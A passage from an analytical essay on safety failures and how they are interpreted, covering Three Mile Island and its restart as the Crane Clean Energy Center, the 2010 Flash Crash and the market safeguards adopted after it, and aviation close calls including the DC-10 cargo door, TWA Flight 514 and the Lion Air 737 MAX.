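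Advocates had already made most of these arguments about Three Mile Island. They said that the containment had worked and that the equipment would have coped if the operators had left it alone. Devine's remark that the accident was the best thing that ever happened is a cheerful version of the redemption defence. According to this defence, the 1979 accident was a warning that the industry has already heeded, so the old failure is a reason for confidence.

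Downer accepts that all four defences contain some truth. Plants differ, and people learn from mistakes. But he objects that the same experts can use these defences after every accident, treating each one as an exception and never as evidence against the method of calculation. He cites an estimate that reactors have had serious meltdowns about once in every 3,000 reactor-years, far more often than official assessments predict.

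This is a strong case against trusting the official figures, but a weaker one against reactors. As evidence that nuclear power "escaped" from Fukushima, Downer notes that the number of reactors planned, proposed or under construction worldwide rose from 547 before the accident to 558 a year later. But that count includes proposals, which are easy to make, and Germany shut 8 of its 17 reactors within months. A government could also stop believing that accidents happen only once in 100,000 years and still prefer nuclear power to coal. It would then need to defend the accidents as tolerable, which advocates usually do by counting deaths. Downer objects that this leaves out the financial cost. By November 2013 Japan had set aside about $80 billion for the clean-up, not including dismantling the reactors.

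### Three Mile Island as a success

The same choice of measure helps explain how the 1979 accident became a success story. ASME's introduction to Devine's talk calls it "pretty minor" as disasters go, because very little radioactive material escaped and nobody has linked a death to it. It also says the accident effectively halted plans for new American reactors. Advocates often combine these two claims to argue that the country overreacted, but that argument is much weaker if construction was stopping anyway.

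Adams is more careful and treats the accident as one more obstacle for an industry that had already stopped getting orders. One of his main regrets is that the country lost most of its investment in factories and skilled workers, even though the large components had worked as intended.

Unit 1 ran until 20 September 2019, although it was licensed to run until 2034. *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?* (Pell, Hearty and Allard, Physics Today, 2022) links the retirement of American reactors to cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand. In September 2024 Unit 1's owner, Constellation, announced that it would restart the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Crane Clean Energy Center (CCEC)*. The company had by then dropped the old name, and the reactor is now called the Crane Clean Energy Center.

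By October 2026 the restart was well advanced but not complete. The federal government had lent Constellation $1 billion towards it in 2025. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission let the company transfer grid connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported on 28 September that the NRC and the Department of Energy had found no significant environmental impact. Constellation still needed the NRC to approve an exemption and three changes to its licence. It expected to return the reactor to the grid in 2027 and wanted to run it until 2054.

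Investment in the restart was driven mostly by the price of electricity, so the restart doesn't show that the reassuring reading finally won. Unit 1 closed when power was cheap and is reopening because a customer has promised to buy its output for two decades. The restart does show that the accident no longer rules out investment in the site, at least for a reactor that ran for decades without a serious accident. Unit 2, where the core melted, has a different owner and remains in monitored storage.

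## The 2010 Flash Crash: trading records, rival explanations and new rules

Within months of the Flash Crash, investigators had a record of every trade in the market where it began, including the accounts on both sides and the time to the second. This was much better evidence than engineers had at Three Mile Island, where they waited six years to see the bottom of the reactor vessel. Economists still disagree about what caused the crash, and the exchange disagrees with critics of automated trading about what to learn from it.

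Two federal agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. Their preliminary report came out twelve days after the crash and, according to Compliance Week, found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism. The agencies' staffs gave their conclusions on 30 September 2010 in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

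The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A **future** is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. When an E-mini expires, the two sides settle in cash rather than shares, so the buyer gains if the index has risen and the seller gains if it has fallen. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 in May 2010. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself against a falling market without selling the shares.

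**Liquidity** is the ease of trading without moving the price much. It depends on the orders already waiting in the market. If there are buyers for only 20 contracts at the best price, someone who wants to sell 100 must accept a lower price for the other 80.

### From 2:32 to 2:45 p.m.

Investors were already nervous on 6 May because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones average was down about 2.5 percent, and buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes the regulators' summary of the next few minutes, which is almost second by second.

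At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but the press soon identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time.

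High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the price fell 3 percent. Arbitrageurs, who profit by buying in one market and selling the same thing at a higher price in another, bought the cheap futures and sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the fall to the stock market.

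Few other buyers were left by 2:45:13, and the high-frequency traders were largely trading with one another. In the next 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. Waiting buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent.

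At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds, a safeguard designed to interrupt chains of automatic selling. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. A fall can trigger some of these orders, and the resulting sales push the price down further and trigger more. The exchange's system halts trading when it detects that stop orders would move the E-mini more than six index points. During the halt, traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, and the market reopens with an auction at a single price.

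Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied, then rose, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the plunge. In *The Flash Crash*, first written in 2010, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues calculate that the E-mini fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4 percent in 23.

### Shares for a penny

Individual shares kept falling after futures prices had begun to recover. At about 2:45, the sudden drop triggered automatic pauses in many trading firms' systems. Staff at each firm then had to decide whether to resume trading. The prices might be errors, or the exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave the firm with only one side of a deal. Some traders feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms resumed trading but offered worse prices, and a significant number withdrew altogether.

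Pausing made sense for each firm, but together the pauses removed most of the market's buyers. This is another case of safeguards failing together, because the firms were all reacting to the same fall in prices.

Some of the remaining buy orders were never meant to be filled. Market makers, firms that commit to quoting prices at which they will buy and sell, had to keep quoting even when they did not want to trade. They could satisfy the rule with a **stub quote**, such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. When the real orders ran out, investors' orders to trade at the best available price were filled at stub-quote prices. At 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures began to recover, some shares in the consultancy Accenture, which had been trading at about $40, sold for one cent.

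By about 3:00 most shares were back to sensible prices. Over 98 percent of the shares traded in the previous 20 minutes had changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, but more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at prices at least 60 percent away from it. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' own regulator, agreed to cancel all of those trades. A sale at 59 percent below the 2:40 price still stood. Several firms told the regulators that they disliked how the exchanges had arrived at the 60 percent threshold, and that uncertainty over cancellations affected their willingness to trade.

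Part of the harm ended because a designed safeguard worked, and part because people checked their data and resumed trading. The exchanges later reversed some of the remaining harm under a rule whose threshold nobody could have known in advance.

### The large seller

Much of the press read the regulators' report as blaming a single order. Mother Jones (2010) reported that a large sale of E-minis had caused the crash. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, thought the report had overturned the general belief that high-frequency traders were responsible.

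CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected the day after the report's date. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini trading and less than 9 percent of trading during the sale. In the three and a half minutes before the low, the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales. The seller sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising.

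These percentages are a weaker defence than they seem, because they compare the sale with all trading, including contracts that high-frequency traders passed back and forth. Net sales are a more useful measure. Between 2:32 and 2:45, sellers other than middlemen sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while buyers other than middlemen bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 contracts in that period, more than the entire difference of 30,000.

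The program also made matters worse by selling faster as volume rose. Based on the five-minute trading figures in CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), a program aiming for 9 percent of volume would have sold about 1,300 contracts a minute between 2:30 and 2:35, and about 4,500 a minute between 2:40 and 2:45. Some of the extra volume was hot-potato trading, which brought in no new buyers, but the program's rule still required it to sell faster.

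It is still hard to say that the sale alone caused the crash, because two other programs at least as large had run in the previous year, one of them by the same company, without a similar crash. The seller's tactics are also in dispute. Nanex, a firm that sells market data, argued that the program never accepted a price already on offer but waited for buyers to accept its own. Menkveld and Yueshen examined the seller's orders and found that about half were market orders, which take the best price available.

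The most defensible explanation for the crash is a big, fast sale in a thin market. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) took a similar view. He thought there was "no one culprit" and that connections between markets had made the disruption worse.

### The high-frequency traders

The government's description of the futures market drew on early work by Kirilenko and his colleagues, some of whom worked for the CFTC. The economists sorted trading accounts by their behaviour in the three days before the crash, so that behaviour during the crash could not affect the grouping. They classed an account as a middleman if it traded a lot but kept returning to a small holding. They labelled the busiest middlemen high-frequency traders and the rest market makers.

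They found that the two groups of middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. Middlemen can handle small mismatches between buyers and sellers, but groups willing to take so little risk could not absorb the sale of 75,000 contracts on 6 May. This part of the explanation does not require anyone to have panicked or misbehaved.

The high-frequency traders also tended to trade the last few contracts available at a price just before the price moved. Suppose buyers want 100 more contracts at 1,100 and the next buyers are at 1,099.75. A fast trader who expects a fall sells to the last buyers at 1,100, and slower sellers have to accept less. On a calm day this brings the price change forward by a few milliseconds, but in a market that is already falling it can hasten the next fall and help drive the price down.

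It is unclear how much blame high-frequency traders deserve, and the economists who studied them changed their wording over the years. In 2011 Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had exacerbated it by their response to the selling. In the 2014 version they wrote, similarly, that the traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. In the version published in 2017 they led with a different finding, that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell, although the relationship between prices and the ordinary market makers' holdings did.

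The newer finding is evidence against the idea that the fast traders suddenly changed how they traded on 6 May. But if their usual behaviour makes a bad fall worse, the danger is present every day, and a large enough seller is all it takes to trigger it. In the two-factor terms used earlier, we learn little from the finding about how often such sellers appear. It suggests that nothing these traders did differently that day made q, the chance that the market fails to cope, unusually high.

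Outsiders could not easily check the work. The economists say the CFTC shut off academic access to the data after their first results appeared, and they cite a Reuters report whose headline attributes the shutdown to CME Group.

Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of automated trading, argued that the problem was the hot-potato volume, not the order from Kansas. It calculated from the regulators' percentages that about 424,000 contracts had traded in four minutes. The exchange's table shows only about 248,000 in five minutes, so the regulators had probably counted each contract twice, once for the buyer and once for the seller. The higher figure makes the trading look more frantic than it was, but the error does not refute Themis's argument, because frantic trading did speed up the sale.

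### Signs in the order flow

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that the danger had been building for hours before the crash. Market makers earn a little on each trade when customers buy and sell for unrelated reasons, but if most customers are selling because they know something the market makers don't, the market makers end up holding contracts that are about to lose value. Easley and his co-authors call such order flow toxic, and expect market makers to leave when it becomes too toxic.

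They measure it by dividing trading into "buckets" of equal volume and estimating how much of each bucket came from eager buyers (B) and how much from eager sellers (S). With n buckets of V contracts each, the measure, called VPIN, is

VPIN = (|B₁ − S₁| + … + |Bₙ − Sₙ|) / nV

A bucket of 10,000 contracts with 7,000 from buyers and 3,000 from sellers has an imbalance of 4,000, or 0.4 of the total. Easley and his co-authors found that the measure was abnormally high in the hours before the crash, and suggested that regulators and traders could use it as a warning.

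Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in 2014. They found that VPIN peaked after the crash, not before, and that it was a poor predictor of volatility after controlling for trading volume. Part of the difficulty is that Easley and his co-authors infer the split between buying and selling from price changes. Such a measure will tend to rise whenever prices move sharply, whether or not any trader knows something that others don't. Easley and his co-authors rejected the criticism, and the dispute became one about how to calculate VPIN correctly.

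A single crash could not have shown whether VPIN is a reliable warning. A useful alarm gives few false warnings, so the test needs to include all the days when VPIN was high and nothing happened. The critics have the stronger argument so far, because VPIN depends so much on how one sorts the trades that an exchange could not safely act on it.

### Markets cut off from one another

Shares in a single American company trade on many exchanges and private venues at once. A seller on one venue is usually connected to buyers on all the others, because arbitrageurs buy where the price is low and sell where it is higher. According to Menkveld (2017), when arbitrageurs stop doing this, a large seller in one market meets only the buyers in that market, and the price can suddenly jump.

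Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) think this happened on 6 May. They treat the gap between prices in different venues as a sign of how well arbitrage is working. They write in an article for INSEAD Knowledge that gaps opened just before the crash, and that the stocks that showed them first crashed first. Ananth Madhavan's 2012 study, *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, also found that measures of fragmentation helped explain which prices moved most.

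Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Prices can drift apart because arbitrageurs have left, but a market that is beginning to fall will also frighten arbitrageurs away, so the order of events does not prove which caused the other. Although the E-mini trades in only one place, fragmentation can explain why it lost the support of buyers in other markets. Fragmentation explains the chaos in individual shares better than it explains the first few minutes of the crash.

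### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao at the request of the United States. He traded E-minis on his own account from his parents' house in west London, and the 2010 report had not mentioned him.

American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's complaint, he used a program to keep large sell orders a little above the market price, moving them as the price moved so that nobody would take them. Other traders would see what looked like many sellers and expect the price to fall. On 6 May he ran the program for more than two hours, with orders worth up to about $200 million. At times they made up over a fifth of all sell orders in the market.

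He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

Neither offence required prosecutors to show that he had caused the crash. He switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, which makes it harder to argue that he caused the crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded in their account of the crash that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused it. He may still have helped to thin the market and make traders nervous before 2:40. Research on completed trades can reveal little about this, because spoofing orders are meant to be cancelled before they trade.

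If a man working alone from a suburban house could help to set off a crash, that would be alarming even if he broke the law. Blaming a lawbreaker is still attractive because it implies that the market needs enforcement rather than a redesign. The "compliance defence" of nuclear power, which Downer describes, had the same appeal.

### What the five-second pause proved

CME Group had published its first account four days after the crash. It said that its pause had worked very well by giving buyers time to return, that its markets had been orderly and that it had cancelled no trades. In its October statement it went further and credited the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally". It blamed the disorder in shares on differences between stock exchanges' rules. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a falling stock, for example, orders could go to other venues that had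 not slowed.

This is the strongest version of the reassuring reading, and people outside the company accepted much of it. The regulators thought the pause showed that stopping a market could give traders time to reconsider. Kirilenko and his colleagues, who criticized high-frequency trading, also recommended more such pauses.

The lowest price came at the moment trading stopped, which is striking, but this is only one case, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause. With so few buy orders left, any new buyer might have pushed the price up again, so a rebound after such an extreme fall does not by itself show that the pause caused it. The best evidence for the exchange's case is the mechanism, since a halt that stops sales but lets in new buy orders should help when buy orders are scarce.

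CME Group's claim that its market was orderly throughout is weaker. The company argued, based on how far each price moved, that the E-mini futures market had been much deeper than the market for SPY. The regulators later counted the orders and found that, at the low, the E-mini had fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders, while the smaller SPY market had the equivalent of about 1,200.

Another safeguard, the market-wide circuit breaker, was never triggered. Under the rules of the time, it halted trading if the Dow fell 10 percent before 2:30 p.m., or 20 percent later in the afternoon. The Dow fell about 9 percent at its worst, so the breaker did not halt trading even while some shares were selling for a penny. Regulators took this as a sign that the limits needed changing.

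Many people in the industry were alarmed. In a survey of American retail financial advisers that June, over 80 percent named an over-reliance on computers and high-frequency trading as a main contributor to the day's volatility. The recovery did little to reassure them or Themis. A pause might stop the next crash, but it would leave in place the trading they blamed.

### New safeguards for the same market

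Regulators began changing the rules before they had finished investigating the crash. On 10 June 2010 the SEC approved a circuit breaker that would stop trading nationwide for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In September it extended the rule to about a thousand large companies and some exchange-traded funds, and approved clearer rules for cancelling trades. When the final report appeared, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, told ThinkAdvisor (2010) and other outlets that the report reaffirmed the importance of these steps.

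It was sensible for regulators to introduce trading pauses before the argument over the cause was settled, because a pause may help whether the sudden selling comes from a mutual fund, a spoofer or a software fault. A tax on rapid trading or a limit on the number of exchanges would have been much harder to justify while the cause was still disputed.

Other changes followed:

- **Stub quotes.** From December 2010 market makers had to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best price in the market, 8 percent for the largest stocks during most of the day.
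- **Limits on price moves.** In 2013 exchanges began to replace the single-stock circuit breakers with a system called limit up-limit down. It blocks trades too far from the average price of the last five minutes, usually 5 percent for large stocks. If the market stays stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.
- **Market-wide halts.** The first threshold came down from 10 percent to 7, and exchanges now measure it on the S&P 500.
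- **The audit trail.** The SEC ordered exchanges and brokers in 2012 to build one database of every order and trade in American shares and options. Brokers did not start reporting to it until 2020. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring the names and addresses of individual customers, and an appeals court struck down the plan for paying for the database.

Congress had also banned spoofing explicitly in July 2010, in the Dodd-Frank Act, a large reform that came mainly from the 2008 financial crisis.

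Nearly all of these changes added safeguards to the existing market. The stub-quote rule did change what market makers could do, but it did not require them to offer many shares at their new prices or to keep quoting when trading became dangerous. In 2011, an advisory committee to the two agencies suggested that they consider rewarding firms that kept quoting in bad conditions and charging firms that cancelled huge numbers of orders. The agencies imposed neither measure across the market. High-frequency trading remained legal and common. Trading became more fragmented, and by early 2025 about half of American share trading took place away from the public exchanges.

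The new rules therefore reflected the warning reading that the old safeguards were inadequate, but mostly kept to the reassuring reading that the market itself was not badly designed. Madhavan had expected the reforms to help but not to rule out another flash crash, perhaps with a different trigger.

### 24 August 2015

The first severe test came on a Monday morning after a steep fall in Chinese shares. The Dow fell by more than 1,000 points within minutes of the opening. The limit up-limit down system paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds.

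Such a fund owns a collection of shares, and its own shares trade like those of a company. Arbitrageurs normally keep the fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the underlying shares had opened late or were paused, so arbitrageurs could not tell what the funds were worth. They withdrew, the funds fell, and the system paused the funds as well. Some reopened with too few buyers and were paused again. One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 briefly traded about a quarter below its previous close, although the index had fallen only a little over 5 percent.

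The rules partly worked. The sales at a penny were not repeated, and the limits stopped each price from falling too far at once. But the limits applied to one security at a time, and a fund's value depends on hundreds of securities. Pausing trading in one stock to protect its buyers can remove information that others need to price a fund that holds it.

Exchanges responded by adjusting the safeguard again. They changed how it set its limits after a difficult opening, and made reopening auctions wait longer when buyers and sellers were far out of balance.

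### Later flash crashes

Sudden falls and recoveries also happened in markets that the new share-trading rules did not cover. On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped sharply and rebounded within about 12 minutes, with no obvious news to explain it. Kirilenko and his colleagues write in a post for LSE that the 2010 crash had seemed an isolated event until then.

In October 2016, early in the Asian trading day, the pound lost about 9 percent against the dollar within minutes. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, investigated and found no single cause. It thought pauses in the Chicago futures market might have worsened the fall, because dealers elsewhere used futures prices as a guide and withdrew when those prices disappeared. In 2010 the Chicago exchange had credited a similar pause with starting a recovery. A pause seems more likely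 to help when other markets do not rely on the paused market's prices.

CME Group continued to defend pauses after 2010. According to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018), the exchange halted stock-index futures several times one evening in December 2018, for ten seconds each time, and said this had prevented harder moves. As in 2010, it explained that pauses let people enter the market, and the claim is again difficult to check without a comparison. It has since added safeguards. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, current in 2026, describes a two-minute pause if S&P 500 futures move more than 3.5 percent within an hour overnight, on top of a firm limit of 7 percent.

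Share prices fell far enough to reach the lower market-wide threshold four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the coronavirus pandemic. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes and then resumed. Investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, and prices kept falling for some time afterwards, so these were not flash crashes. The halts did show that the whole market could stop and restart in an orderly way.

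A more familiar kind of failure occurred at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022, when a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the remaining $189 billion went to a program that began selling it in small pieces. The trader cancelled the order after the program had sold $1.4 billion. By then, share indices across Europe had dropped, with Stockholm's down about 8 percent at one point. The trader had been able to override a long list of pop-up warnings without reading them all. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

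The Citigroup figures could be read as reassuring or alarming. The bank's controls stopped more than half of the mistaken order, and a person stopped nearly all the rest, but the $1.4 billion that got through was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

The limit up-limit down safeguard, which did not exist in 2010, itself caused trouble in June 2024. A fault in its data, possibly from new software, paused trading in about 40 stocks in New York. Some Berkshire Hathaway shares, which had been trading at over $600,000 each, appeared to sell for $185. The exchange cancelled the trades.

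The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 gives some idea of what can happen without common limits. After President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, prices fell so fast that trading platforms automatically closed around $19 billion of positions customers had financed with borrowed money. These forced sales pushed prices down further, much as stop orders can, and a few smaller coins briefly traded at close to zero. No rule paused trading across the platforms. The comparison with shares is imperfect because cryptocurrency traders borrow far more heavily, and a pause would not have repaid their loans.

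## Aviation close calls and what was done about them

Regulators changed the rules for share trading while economists were still arguing about the cause of the Flash Crash. After a close call in the air, the cause is often easier to find, because the aircraft and its crew have survived. In some of the best-known cases, people knew within weeks what had nearly killed a crew, but a similar failure later killed other people. The difficulty was getting that knowledge to the people who needed it and getting someone to act on it.

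In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, can issue an airworthiness directive, which has the force of law. A manufacturer can send airlines a service bulletin, which is only advice.

### The DC-10's cargo door

On 12 June 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 took off from Detroit with 67 people aboard and a cargo door that only seemed to be locked. On the DC-10, an electric motor drove four latches into place to hold the door shut. A ground worker then pulled down a handle that slid a lockpin behind each latch, closed a small vent in the door and switched off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches stopped short, the pins would not fit and the handle was not supposed to move. The vent would then stay open, keeping the aircraft from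 building up pressure.

That evening the latches stopped short, and the worker forced the handle down with his knee. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973), he noticed that the vent had closed slightly crooked and showed it to a mechanic, who approved the aircraft for departure. Forcing the handle had defeated the pins, the vent and the warning light, which never came on. Later tests showed that about 120 pounds of force could bend the mechanism enough to close the handle without engaging the pins, and that the bending could also switch off the light.

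The cargo door blew off at 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the cargo hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin pushed part of the floor down into the hold. The cables controlling the tail and the rear engine ran through the floor beams. The captain lost the rudder and most of his control over the aircraft's pitch, but he got back to Detroit using the ailerons on the wings and the two remaining engines. The aircraft ran partly off the runway after landing. The NTSB counted 11 minor injuries, although the FAA wrote in a later summary that nobody was hurt.

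The crew's great skill and good luck, rather than any designed safeguard, saved this aircraft. Some of the cables survived, and nobody was sitting in the lounge above the hold. The French investigation bureau, BEA, points out how lightly loaded the floor was.

On 6 July the NTSB recommended that the FAA make it physically impossible to close the handle unless the pins were in place, and require vents between the cabin and the hold so that losing a door would not make the floor collapse. The FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, replied the next day in a letter that the NTSB printed with its report. He said that airlines were already checking the doors and would make some modifications within 300 flying hours, but that complete venting might not be feasible.

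FAA staff had drafted an airworthiness directive, but Shaffer dropped it after a telephone call with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, and let the company issue service bulletins instead. He recalled in an interview on the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Safety*, a 1976 television programme, that they had known what the problem was and how to fix it, and had expected every aircraft to have the fix by that Friday evening. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reported that records from a congressional inquiry showed several aircraft still lacked the modifications eight months after the bulletin.

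The manufacturer and the regulator had earlier warnings too. A cargo door had blown off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, and before Windsor airlines had sent in more than a hundred reports of trouble closing the doors. In June 1972 Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that had worked on the door, wrote that it seemed "inevitable" that DC-10 doors would come open over the next 20 years, and that he expected this "to usually result in the loss of the airplane". His managers did not pass the memo on because, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, they thought McDonnell Douglas must already know.

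Shaffer and Applegate agreed that the door could open in flight. Shaffer treated the Windsor incident as a latch fault with a known repair, while Applegate thought about what an open door would do to the rest of the aircraft. In the two-factor model, the bulletins were meant to lower r, the rate at which doors came open, and did almost nothing about q, the chance that an open door would destroy the aircraft.

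On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door at about 11,000 feet after leaving Paris. The seats above the hold were occupied. The floor gave way, six passengers fell out with their seats, and the collapse cut the control cables to the tail. The aircraft hit a forest 77 seconds later, and all 346 people died.

The aircraft lacked the support plate that one of the 1972 bulletins had specified to stop people from forcing the handle. But McDonnell Douglas's records showed that the company had fitted one before delivery. In its account, the FAA therefore doubts that a directive would have prevented the crash. That doubt is reasonable for the latch, because an inspector who checked the paperwork would have found nothing wrong. The same argument is a much weaker excuse for the FAA's failure to require adequate floor vents, which would have given the aircraft a chance however badly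 the door was closed. The French commission of inquiry found that all of these risks had already been evident at Windsor and that no effective correction had followed. It recommended mandatory directives, whatever they cost, whenever safety was at serious risk.

The FAA now made the 1972 door modifications compulsory, in a directive of 6 March, three days after the crash. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974), a letter to the FAA written later that month, refers to this directive. In 1975 another directive required stronger or better-vented floors on all the wide-body airliners then in service, including those made by Boeing, Lockheed and Airbus.

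For the doors themselves, the FAA looked only at the DC-10 until 1989, when a cargo door tore off a United Airlines Boeing 747 near Honolulu and nine passengers were lost at sea. The NTSB found Boeing and the FAA partly to blame for responding too slowly after a door opened on a Pan Am 747 two years earlier. The FAA's focus on the DC-10 resembles what Downer calls the relevance defence in nuclear power. It is easy to treat a failure as specific to one design, especially when that design does have an unusual fault.

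### A warning that reached one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was flying towards Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in cloud at 7,000 feet when the controller cleared it for the approach. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231* quotes the captain as saying, "Eighteen hundred is the bottom." The crew's chart showed 1,800 feet only for a stretch closer to the airport. The lowest safe altitude where they were was 3,400 feet. The aircraft flew into Mount Weather, 25 nautical miles from the airport, and all 92 people aboard died.

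The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) gives the crew's early descent as the probable cause, but traces it to unclear air traffic control procedures. Pilots tended to assume that a controller who cleared them for an approach had made sure they could descend safely. Controllers assumed that pilots would keep to the altitudes on the chart until the final part of the approach. The FAA had known for several years that people were misunderstanding its terms.

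Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to a history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the system's own newsletter. The crew reported the incident through an internal programme United had recently started, and the airline warned its other pilots, but it had no established way of warning TWA's.

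United responded much better than the FAA had after Windsor. The crew admitted an embarrassing mistake, and the airline treated it as a warning and acted within weeks. But pilots at every airline used similar charts and heard the same words from controllers, so a notice to United's crews protected only a fraction of the people at risk.

In 1975 the FAA offered pilots and controllers limited immunity if they reported their own mistakes. The *Summary of Task Force Recommendations* (1975), by a group reviewing the agency's safety work, commends it for bringing back and widening its "no-fault report policy". Many pilots were still reluctant to report themselves to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to receive the reports. The industry-wide reporting system opened in April 1976.

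A pilot who makes a mistake fills in a form with their name and telephone number. NASA's analysts read it and may call for more details. They send back the part of the form with the pilot's name and remove anything else that could identify anyone involved before adding the report to a database. The FAA agreed not to penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though this does not cover crimes or accidents.

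When several pilots describe the same hazard, or one describes something urgent, the analysts can alert whoever is responsible for it. One issue of the newsletter lists recent alerts about confusing taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana and false terrain warnings near one in California. These problems may seem minor, but a misleading chart would once have seemed minor too.

No one can know whether such a system would have saved Flight 514. A report would have had only six weeks to reach an analyst and go out to other airlines as a warning. The system also cannot ensure that a warning reaches people who can act on it, as the case of the Boeing 757s showed.

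The crash also led to a safeguard that works even if pilots never hear about another crew's mistake. Werfelman (2024) links the crash to the adoption of equipment that warns crews when they are flying towards the ground, and to clearer communication from controllers. The crew of Flight 514 had heard a warning horn at 100 feet above the ground, and again six seconds later, just before they hit the mountain. A modern system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, so it can warn the crew early enough for them to respond.

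### Lion Air's last two flights in one aircraft

The lesson of a close call can also fail to reach the next crew, even when that crew works for the same airline and flies the same aircraft a day later. On 28 October 2018, engineers in Bali replaced a sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, but the replacement was about 21 degrees out of alignment. When the aircraft took off for Jakarta that night, the captain's control column began to shake, warning that the wing was about to lose lift. Soon afterwards the nose began to dip without any command from the pilots.

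The cause was MCAS, a system that lowered the nose automatically when the sensor indicated too steep an angle. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The crew tried several checklists and, with help from an off-duty pilot sitting in the cockpit, turned off the motor that was moving the tail surface. They flew on to Jakarta with the control column shaking all the way. FlightGlobal reports that Indonesian investigators called the decision to continue "highly unusual".

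The captain described three problems with the instruments and warning lights in the maintenance log, but did not mention the shaking control column or the switches that had saved the aircraft. Engineers worked on the faults he had listed, tested the systems and cleared the aircraft to fly. The next crew took off in the morning without knowing what the previous one had done. They kept the aircraft under control for about ten minutes before it dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

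Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not. The off-duty pilot is probably part of the answer, since he could watch the controls while the other two flew. The missing log entries are another part. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report, PT. Lion Mentari Airlines, Boeing 737-8 (MAX); PK-LQP* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), treats them as a contributing factor because they made it harder for the engineers to find the fault and for the next crew to recognise it.

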